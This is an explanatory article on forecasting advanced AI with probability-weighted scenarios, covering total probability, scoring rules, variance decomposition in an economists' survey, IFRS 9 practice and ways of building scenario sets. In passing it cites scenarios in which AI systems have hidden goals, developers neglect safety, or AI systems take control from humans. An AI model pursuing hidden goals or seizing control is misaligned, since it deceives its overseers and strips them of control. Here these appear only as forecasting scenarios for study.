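# Weighted scenario mixtures in forecasting advanced AI

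## What a weighted scenario mixture is

A weighted scenario mixture is a forecast made by listing several possible futures, giving each a probability, working out what would follow in each, and averaging the results with the probabilities as weights. People who forecast AI often use this method because much of what they want to predict, such as jobs, growth, or when some powerful system will arrive, seems to depend on how fast the technology improves, which nobody knows.

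In a hypothetical case, a ministry wants to know the probability that its country's unemployment rate will be above 10% at the end of 2035. Its forecaster thinks the answer depends most on AI, and defines three scenarios in which AI progress until then is slow, steady or fast.

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Chance of high unemployment in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
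| Steady progress | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Fast progress | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.145 |

The forecast is 14.5%. More than half of it comes from the fast-progress scenario, even though the forecaster gives that scenario only a one-in-five chance. The 40% in that row therefore deserves the most scrutiny. Raising it to 60% would lift the total to 18.5%. Doubling the 5% in the slow row would lift the total only to 16%.

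### The law behind the sum

Write X for the event and S₁, S₂ and so on for the scenarios. P(X|S₁) means the probability of X given that S₁ happens. The table then applies the law of total probability:

P(X) = P(X|S₁)P(S₁) + P(X|S₂)P(S₂) + … + P(X|Sₖ)P(Sₖ)

*The law of total probability*, a page of teaching notes from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI), gives a short proof. One of the scenarios must happen, so if X happens, it happens with slow, steady or fast progress. No two of these cases can occur together, so the probability of X is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of each case is the probability of its scenario times the probability of X within that scenario. In the notes' example, a rider has a 0.3 chance of a green light at one junction. The chance of green at the next junction is 0.6 after a green and 0.4 after a red, so overall it is 0.3 × 0.6 +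 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.46.

The proof assumes that exactly one scenario will come true, so the scenarios can't overlap and must cover everything that could happen. Mathematicians call such a set a partition. If the ministry's forecaster had listed "fast progress" and "a deep recession" as separate scenarios, the sum would count every future containing both of them twice. If the forecaster had left out slow progress, the sum would omit any chance of slow progress with high unemployment. Weights that add up to one don't show that the scenarios form a partition, because anyone can rescale a set of weights to do that.

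The same law covers forecasts of a date or a quantity rather than a single yes-or-no event. For a date, the forecaster estimates the chance that a milestone arrives by 2030 in each scenario and takes the weighted sum. Repeating this for 2031 and every later year gives a complete probability distribution. This distribution is the mixture, the sum of the scenarios' own distributions, each multiplied by its scenario's probability.

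A forecaster can also use the law to reason backwards from an outcome to a scenario. If 2035 ends with unemployment above 10% and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the probability that progress was fast is 0.080 divided by 0.145, or about 55%, up from 20%. People easily confuse this with the 40% chance of high unemployment given fast progress. The two kinds of probability differ much more in a medical example from AMSI. In a population where 1% of women have breast cancer, a test detects 85% of the cancers and wrongly flags 7% of the healthy women. Only about 11% of the women who test positive have cancer.

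### Stories, classes and models

Writers on AI use the word "scenario" for three different things, and only some of them fit the law.

A scenario can be a detailed story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027, with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". The team calls it "one of many possible futures". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that many of the details were individually unlikely. He put the probability of the team's guess about which goals the AIs would end up with at maybe 10% or 20%.

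Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. A story with ten particulars, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance, and one with twenty has about a 1% chance. Choosing the most likely event at every step also doesn't produce a typical future. Lifland gives the example of a world with a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. A writer who always chooses the most likely kind of month will never include a strange one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* argues that surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up, so the single most likely story may have humans losing control at the end of 2027 even though the median date is around 2030 or 2031. *AI 2027*'s own authors also considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later.

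Two endings, or five, therefore do not make a partition. Adding "anything else" to the list would make it one, but nearly all the probability would then fall on an entry that nobody has described. The usual solution is to let each story stand for a broad family of similar futures and assign the weight to the family. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five stories, which differ over matters such as adoption, jobs and cooperation between countries, under three trajectories in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off. A forecaster could reasonably put weights on the three trajectories, but weighting the five stories would require a rule for classifying futures that combine the job market of one story with the diplomacy of another.

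Classes of outcomes are well suited to forming a partition, but they need clear boundaries. appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gives 5% to a plateau in AI capabilities, 50% to a continued pace and 45% to acceleration, and a reader could use those numbers directly in the formula. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. AI systems in 2030 can do well-scoped tasks that take a person hours or days if progress slows, and many professional tasks that take a month if it continues. A system that can do two-week tasks but not month-long ones falls somewhere between these two classes. This gap doesn't matter in the OECD paper, which assigns no probabilities, but anyone who wanted to add them would first have to decide where one class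 ends and the next begins.

A class that bundles several abilities raises a further difficulty. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Each description covers research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. Software could advance rapidly while household robots improve slowly, and then none of the three descriptions would fit well. The survey therefore asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 who each pick the scenario that best matches the world, and to give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Barring ties, exactly one scenario will be the most common choice, so the question yields a partition even though the descriptions alone do not.

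"Scenario" can also mean a rival model or hypothesis, in which case the uncertainty is about how the world works. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), now known as Bio Anchors, forecasts when AI might become transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast uses six hypotheses about how much computation it takes to train such a system, each starting from a biological comparison. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra divided 90% of the weight among the hypotheses and reserved 10% in case all of them greatly underestimate the computation needed.

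Hypotheses form a partition when no two can both be true and one of them has to be. The first condition is easier to meet, at least on paper. The second is harder because models are simplifications, and every model on a list can be wrong; Cotra's 10% covers one way for that to happen. It is also harder to tell afterwards which hypothesis was right than which class occurred. A panel can vote on the class at the end of 2030. But if someone trains a transformative system and publishes the amount of computation it took, that amount may fit several of the six hypotheses, because each allows a wide range and the ranges overlap.

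### Credences and scores

The numbers in the ministry's table, such as the 0.30 for slow progress, are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. Two sensible people may have different credences in the same statement.

The 5%, 10% and 40% are conditional forecasts, each made assuming that a given scenario happens. The 14.5% is an unconditional forecast, which takes all the scenarios and their probabilities into account. A forecaster can also give an unconditional forecast directly, without a table. Karger and colleagues asked their respondents for both conditional and unconditional forecasts, which can be checked against each other. If the ministry's forecaster directly put the chance of high unemployment at 25%, then either that answer or something in the table would have to change.

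One test of these probabilities is calibration, meaning how closely they match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Nobody can check calibration on a single event, and a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Suppose fifty of a hundred events happen. A forecaster who gave each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but has told nobody which fifty to expect. A forecaster who gave 90% to fifty events, of which 45 happened, and 10% to the rest, of which 5 happened, is just as well calibrated and much more useful.

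A scoring rule reflects the difference. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the gap between the forecaster's stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Over the hundred events, the forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25 and the more discriminating one averages 0.09.

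For the ministry's 14.5%, the penalty is about 0.02 if unemployment stays at or below 10% and about 0.73 if it goes above. Could the forecaster expect to do better by reporting some other number? Suppose the forecaster believes p and reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, and the expected penalty works out as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which vanishes when q equals p. Reporting the true belief of 14.5% gives an expected penalty of about 0.124. Shading it down to zero gives 0.145, and raising it to 40% in order to sound the alarm gives 0.189. A rule with this property is called proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting true beliefs. (Since the Brier score is a penalty, the best score is the lowest; subtract it from 1 to get a score to maximise.)

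Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that distance, the ministry's forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.248 for reporting honestly and 0.145 for reporting zero. Under that rule, anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not minimizes their expected penalty by giving it a probability of zero.

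Forecasters can score only some of the probabilities in a scenario mixture. If progress turns out to be steady, they can use the unemployment figure for 2035 to score the 10% in that row and the 14.5% overall, but not the 40% for fast progress, which accounts for more than half of the total.

### Where the method can fail

The law of total probability is a theorem, so if a mixture gives a misleading forecast, the cause is either the forecaster's inputs or the decision to use a mixture.

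The list of scenarios may be incomplete. The ministry's three speeds have no obvious place for a war that stops chip production, and if such a war counts as slow progress, the 5% in the slow row has to allow for unemployment in wartime. The meaning of a weight can also be unclear. "Fast progress, 20%" could be the chance that some measured ability passes a threshold, the chance that a panel will choose the word "fast", or the forecaster's degree of trust in a model that predicts fast progress, and these numbers can differ. Averaging may be the wrong way to combine the parts. When two models draw on separate evidence about one quantity, there is a case for combining the evidence into a sharper estimate, which averaging the two forecasts does not do. The result is also hard to test, because 2035 comes only once and a forecast of 14.5% is consistent with either outcome.

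## What averaging over scenarios does to a forecast

The survey by Karger and colleagues shows how averaging works with real answers, because respondents supplied both the rows of the table and the total.

The team contacted 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The questions took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. The economists who took part were more junior and more often European than those invited, so the team gave extra weight to underrepresented groups.

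The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it for that. With slow progress, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can handle almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home as fast as most people can. With rapid progress, no human freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots can also fix the plumbing. An ability counts only if the AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

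Respondents gave their conditional and unconditional forecasts as medians, values that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For some outcomes, including GDP growth, they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the rapid-progress scenario and the unconditional forecast.

These are the economists' answers for average annual GDP growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030:

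| Scenario | Average probability | Median growth forecast | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.77 |
| Moderate progress | 47.4% | 2.6% | 1.23 |
| Rapid progress | 14.0% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.47 |

The economists' median unconditional forecast was 2.5%, which matches the sum. But the same calculation for unemployment in 2050 gives 5.6%, while the median unconditional forecast was 5.0%.

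### Why the sum is only a rough check

The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the scenarios' means. Its median generally isn't the weighted average of their medians, and the two can differ a lot when the scenarios are far apart.

In an appendix, Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Both forecasts are bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. (About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its mean.) The mean of the mixture is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.4%. But its median is only about 2.6%, because the scenario without rapid progress has 60% of the probability, which puts the halfway point near the top of that scenario's range.

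The mean is also a strange number to plan around in this case. It lies four standard deviations from the centre of each bell curve, and the forecaster puts the chance of growth between 3.5% and 5% at only about 0.4%.

The economists' scenarios overlap heavily, so their means and medians are probably closer together. But the group's figures could also fail to add up even if every economist is consistent, because the 38.6% is an average over economists while the 2.0% is the median of their medians, and there may be no economist who holds both.

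The authors compared each person's weighted sum with their unconditional forecast, but flagged an answer only if the gap was more than five times the unconditional forecast. For a growth forecast of 2.5%, that means a gap of over 12.5 percentage points, so the check would catch little besides large errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

Their more useful test was whether the unconditional forecast lay between the person's lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Consistent forecasts must pass this test whether they are medians or means. Every scenario puts less than half its probability below any value smaller than the lowest scenario median. The mixture does too, so its median can't be smaller than the lowest scenario median. They invited experts who failed the test to revise their answers, then dropped any forecasts for that outcome and year that still failed. Together, all the checks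 and revisions lowered the economists' median for growth under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3% and left their unconditional median at 2.5%.

### How much of the uncertainty lies between scenarios

A forecast also needs a spread. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits neatly in a mixture.

Suppose scenario i has probability wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the whole mixture has mean μ. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. Within scenario i, then, the mean of the square is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging this over the scenarios and subtracting μ² gives the variance of the mixture:

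Variance = Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ²

Since μ is the weighted average of the μᵢ, the terms Σ wᵢμᵢ² − μ² equal Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)². So

Variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

This is the law of total variance. The first sum is the average variance within the scenarios, and the second measures how far apart their means are.

To apply it, Karger and colleagues had to combine slow and moderate progress, because they had asked economists for percentiles only under rapid progress and unconditionally. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's growth percentiles and pooled the curves. The standard deviation was 1.98 points with rapid progress and 1.36 without it.

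These numbers and the table are enough to roughly reproduce the paper's result. The variance within scenarios is 0.14 × 1.98² + 0.86 × 1.36², or about 2.14. The slow and moderate medians average 2.33%, which is 0.97 points below the median for rapid progress. With only two scenarios, the variance between them is the product of their probabilities times the square of that gap. This is 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.97², or about 0.11, which is 5% of the total. In the paper's calculation, 5.1% of the variance is between scenarios and 94.9% is within them, and the overall standard deviation is 1.49 points.

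A forecaster who replaced each scenario with its mean would lose nearly all the variance, and the standard deviation would fall from 1.49 points to about 0.34. The forecast would allow only two growth rates, about 2.3% and about 3.3%, whereas the economists' pooled forecast gives growth below 1% a chance of more than one in ten. Treating slow and moderate progress as separate scenarios would help little. If the three medians in the table are used in place of means, the differences between scenarios still account for only 8% or 9% of the variance.

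When a scenario report gives one number per scenario, the lowest and highest numbers mark the range of the scenarios' central guesses, not the full range of what could happen.

The share is also low for the other groups surveyed and for outcomes besides growth. Differences between scenarios accounted for at most 7% of the variance in any group's forecasts of labour force participation, household income, unemployment or wealth inequality, in both 2030 and 2050.

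The economists give the rapid-progress scenario a 14% probability, but uncertainty within it still accounts for about 22% of the total variance in growth to 2030. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the pooled forecast are 1.2% and 6.4% under rapid progress, compared with 0.7% and 4.6% overall.

### Answers that cannot fit together

No one reported how uncertain they would be if progress were slow or moderate. That uncertainty was inferred by subtraction, using the law of total variance, and for some people the result was impossible.

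Suppose an economist's unconditional forecast for growth is 2.5%, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.5% and 3.5%. The same economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 3.5% growth in that case, with percentiles of 1% and 6%. A bell curve fitted to the unconditional forecast has a variance of about 0.6. The curve for rapid progress has a variance of about 3.8, and 30% of that is more than 1.1. For the total to be 0.6, the variance under slow or moderate progress would have to be negative.

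We can see the clash without calculating any variances. If there is a 30% chance of rapid progress, and growth then has an even chance of exceeding 3.5%, the overall chance of exceeding 3.5% is at least 15%. But the economist's unconditional answer was 10%. These answers would still pass the test on medians, as long as the forecast for slow progress was no higher than 2.5%.

Karger and colleagues write in their main text that 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent in this way, depending on the question and the year. Their appendix has lower figures, from about 6% to 16%. For the general public, the share reached 42% on one question. Karger and colleagues add that some cases may come from a poorly fitting curve rather than from confused beliefs.

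The variance analysis excludes all of these cases. That was hard to avoid, since a negative variance can't be decomposed, but it may have biased the results. Negative variances arise most easily for people who think rapid progress is likely and its effects are very uncertain, so excluding them could lower both the weight of the rapid scenario and the spread within it.

### What the economists disagree about

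A wide pooled forecast can mean that every economist is unsure, or that each is fairly sure of something different. The authors therefore split the variance a second time. For growth to 2030 the shares are:

| | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement among economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

The 16.1% reflects different expectations about growth under the same scenario. The 0.3% reflects different views of how likely rapid progress is. The 4.9% comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen, not from disagreement among them. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a Twitter thread about the survey that says 5.2% of the variance is between scenarios and attributes it to disagreement about AI capabilities. Only the 0.3%, about a seventeenth of that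 share, comes from such disagreement.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive. Tom Cunningham, an economist who compared forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, had concluded the opposite. In a passage they quote, he writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks sceptics and enthusiasts mostly accept the same economic reasoning but apply it to very different kinds of AI.

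Economists disagree about the chance of rapid AI progress, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If two economists differ by 30 points on the chance of rapid progress, and both expect it to add one point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by 0.3 points.

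A second survey is consistent with this. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls a different set of experts, asked a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey. The median unconditional forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys.

The method can also show that capabilities matter a lot. The paper pairs the imaginary forecaster who expects 8% growth under rapid progress with another who thinks rapid progress is less likely and expects 6%. For this pair, 89% of the variance lies between scenarios. Disagreement across scenarios contributes 11% of the total variance, and disagreement within them contributes 3%.

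Disagreement about AI can end up in the wrong cell of the table, however, and the authors give two ways this can happen. Each scenario bundles several abilities, so two people who assume "rapid progress" may picture different machines. One may also expect AI to only just pass the threshold for rapid progress while the other expects it to go far beyond. The authors think the effect is small, since respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

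Slow and moderate progress share a category, so disagreement about which is more likely counts as disagreement within a scenario. The scenarios also stop at the end of 2030. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 40% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, but some of that could be disagreement about how AI will develop after 2030.

The survey is decent evidence against Cunningham's view of these 69 economists, at least for growth to 2030. It is less informative about the disagreement between economists and people who expect explosive growth, who may be imagining AI well beyond what the "rapid" scenario describes. The authors say that their sample and scenarios may miss the most extreme beliefs about capabilities. They also suspect that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data shown next to each question.

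### Averaging the inputs or averaging the outcomes

Forecasters often use scenarios for one quantity to predict another. They can average the input across scenarios and calculate a single outcome, or calculate an outcome in each scenario and average those. The two methods agree only if the relation between input and outcome is a straight line, or close to one.

Banks meet this problem under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard that covers loans. *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026) explains that banks used to base their provisions for bad loans on defaults that had already happened, but now base them on estimates of future losses, which depend on economic scenarios. The standard calls for "an unbiased and probability-weighted amount" based on a range of possible outcomes.

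A worked example in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 9 Forward-looking information and multiple scenarios* (2016) has three scenarios with practically equal probabilities. Unemployment is 4%, 6% or 8%, and the lender's losses are 75, 100 or 275 respectively. The loss at the average unemployment rate of 6% is 100, but the average of the three losses is 150. A lender who averaged unemployment first would set aside a third too little, because losses increase by 175 if unemployment rises from 6% to 8% but decrease by only 25 if it falls to 4%. Both methods would give 100 if the loss at 8% unemployment were 125.

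The expert group that discussed how to introduce IFRS 9 concluded that a single scenario is not enough when the relation between scenarios and losses isn't linear. Non-linear relations are common in practice, and many respondents to the IFRS Foundation's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment*, including banking regulators and accountancy firms, reported them.

Under IFRS 9, a lender may weight several scenarios, simulate many futures, or adjust the result of a single scenario, because the standard does not prescribe a method or a number of scenarios. According to Mondaq's *IFRS 9 what to expect of an expectation*, many banks use a small set of weighted scenarios instead of the full range of outcomes. A lender need not identify every possible scenario, but it must not ignore an event just because it is unlikely.

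Relying on the most likely scenario can also hide a growing danger. In another of the IFRS Foundation's examples, the chance of a downturn rises from 10% to 30% in a year while the chance of the central scenario falls from 80% to 60%. The central scenario is still the most likely, so a lender who looked only at that scenario would see no change.

The same guidance warns against confusing a scenario's probability with a share of the loans. A lender facing a 15% chance of a downturn can't treat 15% of its loans as having deteriorated, because all the loans face the same economy. A downturn may damage many of them at once or not occur at all. Likewise, a 14% chance of rapid AI progress does not mean 14% of the economy will experience it.

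Economic growth is itself a non-linear case because it compounds, but this hardly matters for the economists in the survey. If each of their three growth rates lasted for 25 years, the economy would on average grow to 1.85 times its present size, compared with 1.84 times at the averaged rate of 2.47%. The difference is larger for the imaginary forecaster with a 40% chance of 8% growth and a 60% chance of 2%. Over the same 25 years, the average outcome is an economy 3.7 times as large, while growth at the averaged rate of 4.4% makes it only 2.9 times as large.

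## How scenario sets are chosen

The calculations so far start from a finished list of scenarios, but two people with the same beliefs about AI can write lists that lead them to different forecasts. Most scenario writers combine a few uncertain factors into whole futures. A forecaster who already has a probability distribution for a single quantity, such as a date, can instead use a few values from it as scenarios.

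### Crossing two uncertainties

In the simplest method, scenario writers list the factors that could shape the outcome, set aside those that matter little or are fairly predictable, and choose two of the rest. They describe two contrasting ways each could turn out, which gives four combinations, and write a story for each combination.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from two such factors. One is whether progress speeds up because AI automates research, or levels off. The other is whether a single dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI.

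Four combinations of this kind form a partition if everyone agrees where the dividing lines are. Their weights depend on whether the two factors are related. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance and centralised development a 40% chance. If the factors are independent, a future with both gets 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If the forecaster thinks fast progress would raise the chance of centralisation to 60%, that future gets 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. The fast and decentralised future then gets 12%, the slow and centralised one 22%, and the slow and decentralised one 48%.

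Two factors also leave out a great deal. Scenario writers still have to decide whether each story includes a recession or a trade war, and readers may take those details as consequences of the two factors. The Centre for Future Generations considered other factors too, and wrote five scenarios instead of four. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, plot the five as points on a chart of speed against concentration, and warn that the positions are approximate. These points do not divide the chart into regions that cover every combination of speed and concentration.

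### Morphological analysis

With morphological analysis, authors can use more factors and then remove the combinations that make no sense. The UK Government Office for Science used this method in 2023, along with workshops with more than 70 experts, to develop the first version of *AI Scenarios 2030*.

The team chose five uncertainties, covering AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. It described two plausible extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations. It then checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties to find those that could not plausibly occur together. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can turn out in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

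For the June 2026 version, the team separated the effect on jobs from adoption, which made six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5. This gives 15,625 possible combinations of scores but only 375 pairs, so working with pairs saves a lot of effort as the number of uncertainties grows.

Voting for diversity makes sense for testing policies against very different conditions, but it is a poor way to find the most likely futures. If two of the thirteen combinations were both likely and rather similar, the experts had a reason to drop one for a more unusual combination. In 2026 the team also added a scenario, an economic boom in which humans keep most of their jobs, partly to balance risks with opportunities. The number of scenarios of a given kind is therefore weak evidence of how probable that kind of future is.

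### Cross-impact balance analysis

A combination can pass every pairwise test and still be hard to believe, because several weak influences may together outweigh a strong one. Cross-impact balance analysis adds up these influences. ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart, developed the method. Its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* lists energy, climate and sustainability research as the method's typical fields.

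Experts first score how strongly each outcome of one factor promotes or hinders each outcome of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3. Suppose they score the effect on wide adoption as +2 for fast AI progress, −1 for low public trust and −2 for strict regulation, and give the opposite scores for narrow adoption. In a scenario that combines these three outcomes with wide adoption, the total is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 for wide adoption and +1 for narrow adoption. The scenario is inconsistent because narrow adoption would fit the other three outcomes better, even though no two of its outcomes exclude each other.

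The analyst repeats this check for each of the other factors. A scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no alternative outcome has a higher total than the one in the scenario. A computer can check and rank every possible combination this way, including those nobody thought to write a story about.

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied the method to the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel had built these scenarios, which climate researchers used widely, around four main storylines about how the world's population, economy and technology might develop. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented futures in which development is highly carbon-intensive. Anyone who averaged over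 the panel's scenarios, or took their range as the range of what could happen, may therefore have given too little weight to high emissions.

A consistency score depends on the experts' judgements about each influence and is higher for futures whose parts reinforce one another, so it does not measure how probable a scenario is. At any given date, some factors may not yet have responded to changes in others. An AI scenario for 2030 with very capable systems and little adoption might therefore score as inconsistent and still be a fair description of that year.

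### Choosing points from a distribution

If the main uncertainty is a single number, the forecaster can start with a probability distribution for it and choose a few values to represent the distribution. The extended Pearson–Tukey rule, which is widely used, takes the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and gives them weights of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185.

Suppose a forecaster wants to plan for the arrival of some advanced AI system. The forecaster puts a 5% chance on its arriving before the start of 2029, 50% before the start of 2035 and 95% before the start of 2059. Counting from the start of 2027, the three dates are 2, 8 and 32 years away:

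0.185 × 2 + 0.63 × 8 + 0.185 × 32 = 11.3 years

The approximate mean arrival date is therefore in the first half of 2038, three years after the median, because the late dates are much further from the median than the early ones. The forecaster can write a scenario for each of the three dates, work out a policy's cost in each, and average the costs with the same weights.

A lognormal distribution, a smooth, skewed curve with a long right tail, can match these percentiles exactly. Its mean is 11.4 years, so the rule's estimate is off by about a month. Giving each date a weight of one third would put the mean at 14 years. The rule is less accurate on spread in this example, giving a standard deviation of 10.1 years compared with the lognormal's 11.6.

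The weights make more sense for a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 1, its 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 below and above the mean. The weighted variance of the three points is then 2 × 0.185 × 1.645², or about 1.001, which nearly matches the curve's variance of 1.

The rule works well for averages but poorly for questions about a particular deadline. Only the earliest of the three points falls before the start of 2034, so the three scenarios give an 18.5% chance of arrival by then, while the lognormal curve gives about 44%. The point at the start of 2029 represents a whole range of early dates, so its weight of 0.185 isn't the probability that the system arrives around that time. The rule also requires a 95th percentile, which a forecaster who gives the system a 10% chance of never arriving doesn't have. That forecaster would need a separate scenario for non-arrival.

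### What recent AI sets vary

Four recent sets of AI scenarios vary quite different things:

| Set | Number of scenarios | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | 4 | Pace of progress to 2030 |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | 5 | Capability, access, security, adoption, effect on jobs, global cooperation |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, each with two endings | Speed of progress and concentration of development, plus other factors |
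| appliedAI Institute | 3 | Pace of progress over 36 months |

The OECD published its four classes in February 2026 as a baseline for later work on AI's impacts. The classes differ in how far AI advances, so they don't specify who controls the technology, how many firms use it or what happens to jobs. A forecaster can make conditional forecasts of these for each class, as economists did for growth in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

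The appliedAI Institute also varies only the speed of progress. It holds some conditions constant across its three scenarios, including the time it takes to build data centres, Europe's dependence on foreign chips and cloud providers, and the slowness of public institutions. It leaves regulation and adoption out of the scenario definitions. But the single speed depends on four drivers: training methods, the autonomy of AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. These could advance at different speeds, as could the abilities grouped together in Karger and colleagues' scenarios.

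The institute's 5% weight for a plateau applies only to its own definition, in which AI improves "only marginally". In its continued-pace scenario, AI improves about as fast as in recent years, so progress at half that pace falls between the two. The OECD has a class for such progress, which slows without stalling. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, even the lowest capability score means AI substantially more capable than in 2026, so its slow scenarios also involve considerable progress. Applying the 5% to those scenarios would probably make slow progress seem much too unlikely.

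The British set varies the most factors, so each of its scenarios also combines the most assumptions. Its only scenario with rapid progress, "Take-Off", also includes AI systems with hidden goals, an arms race between the United States and China, and developers who neglect safety. Giving "Take-Off" a 10% weight therefore means giving at least a 10% probability to all of these occurring together. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress could go well has no scenario to assign that probability to.

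The team generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and lists this as a limitation because legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low. It also leaves out any policy response by the British government, so that departments can test policies against the scenarios. That is reasonable for a stress test, but an unconditional forecast of British unemployment has to account for what the government will do.

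The Centre for Future Generations published its set in July 2025. Its plateau scenario combines technical limits with weak investment and gradual adoption, so it doesn't fit well with a world where investment continues but progress stops. Its "Take-off" scenario includes a race that overrides safety, and can end either with AI bringing abundance and still broadly serving human welfare or with AI systems taking control. The plateau scenario also has more than one ending, which makes it harder to weight. In one of them, a huge training run succeeds and produces much more reliable agents, a breakthrough that readers wouldn't expect from the scenario's label.

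These sets aren't independent. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who wrote the OECD's scenarios with colleagues, also contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' set, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* advised on it. If several sets include a similar future, that is weaker evidence for it than if the sets had been written separately.

### Partition dependence

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how fast AI will progress and gives slow, moderate and rapid progress a weight of one third each. The forecaster then splits rapid progress into two scenarios, one in which AI matches the best human experts and one in which it goes far beyond them, and again weights all the scenarios equally. Each now gets a quarter, so the total weight on rapid progress has risen from a third to a half, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

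The ministry's conditional forecasts for high unemployment are 5%, 10% and 40% across three equally weighted scenarios, which gives a total probability of 18.3%. If the 40% scenario is split into two, each with a 40% forecast, and all four scenarios are weighted equally, the total rises to 23.75%.

Few forecasters would assign equal weights so mechanically, but experiments have found a milder form of the same behaviour, called partition dependence. In a 2003 study by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, students at the University of Chicago judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the following week. Some were asked whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Others were asked whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, which suggests seven. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation,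 and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reports a median answer of 30% in the first group and 15% in the second. An equal split among seven days would give Sunday about 14%, so the median student in the second group gave it barely more than an equal share.

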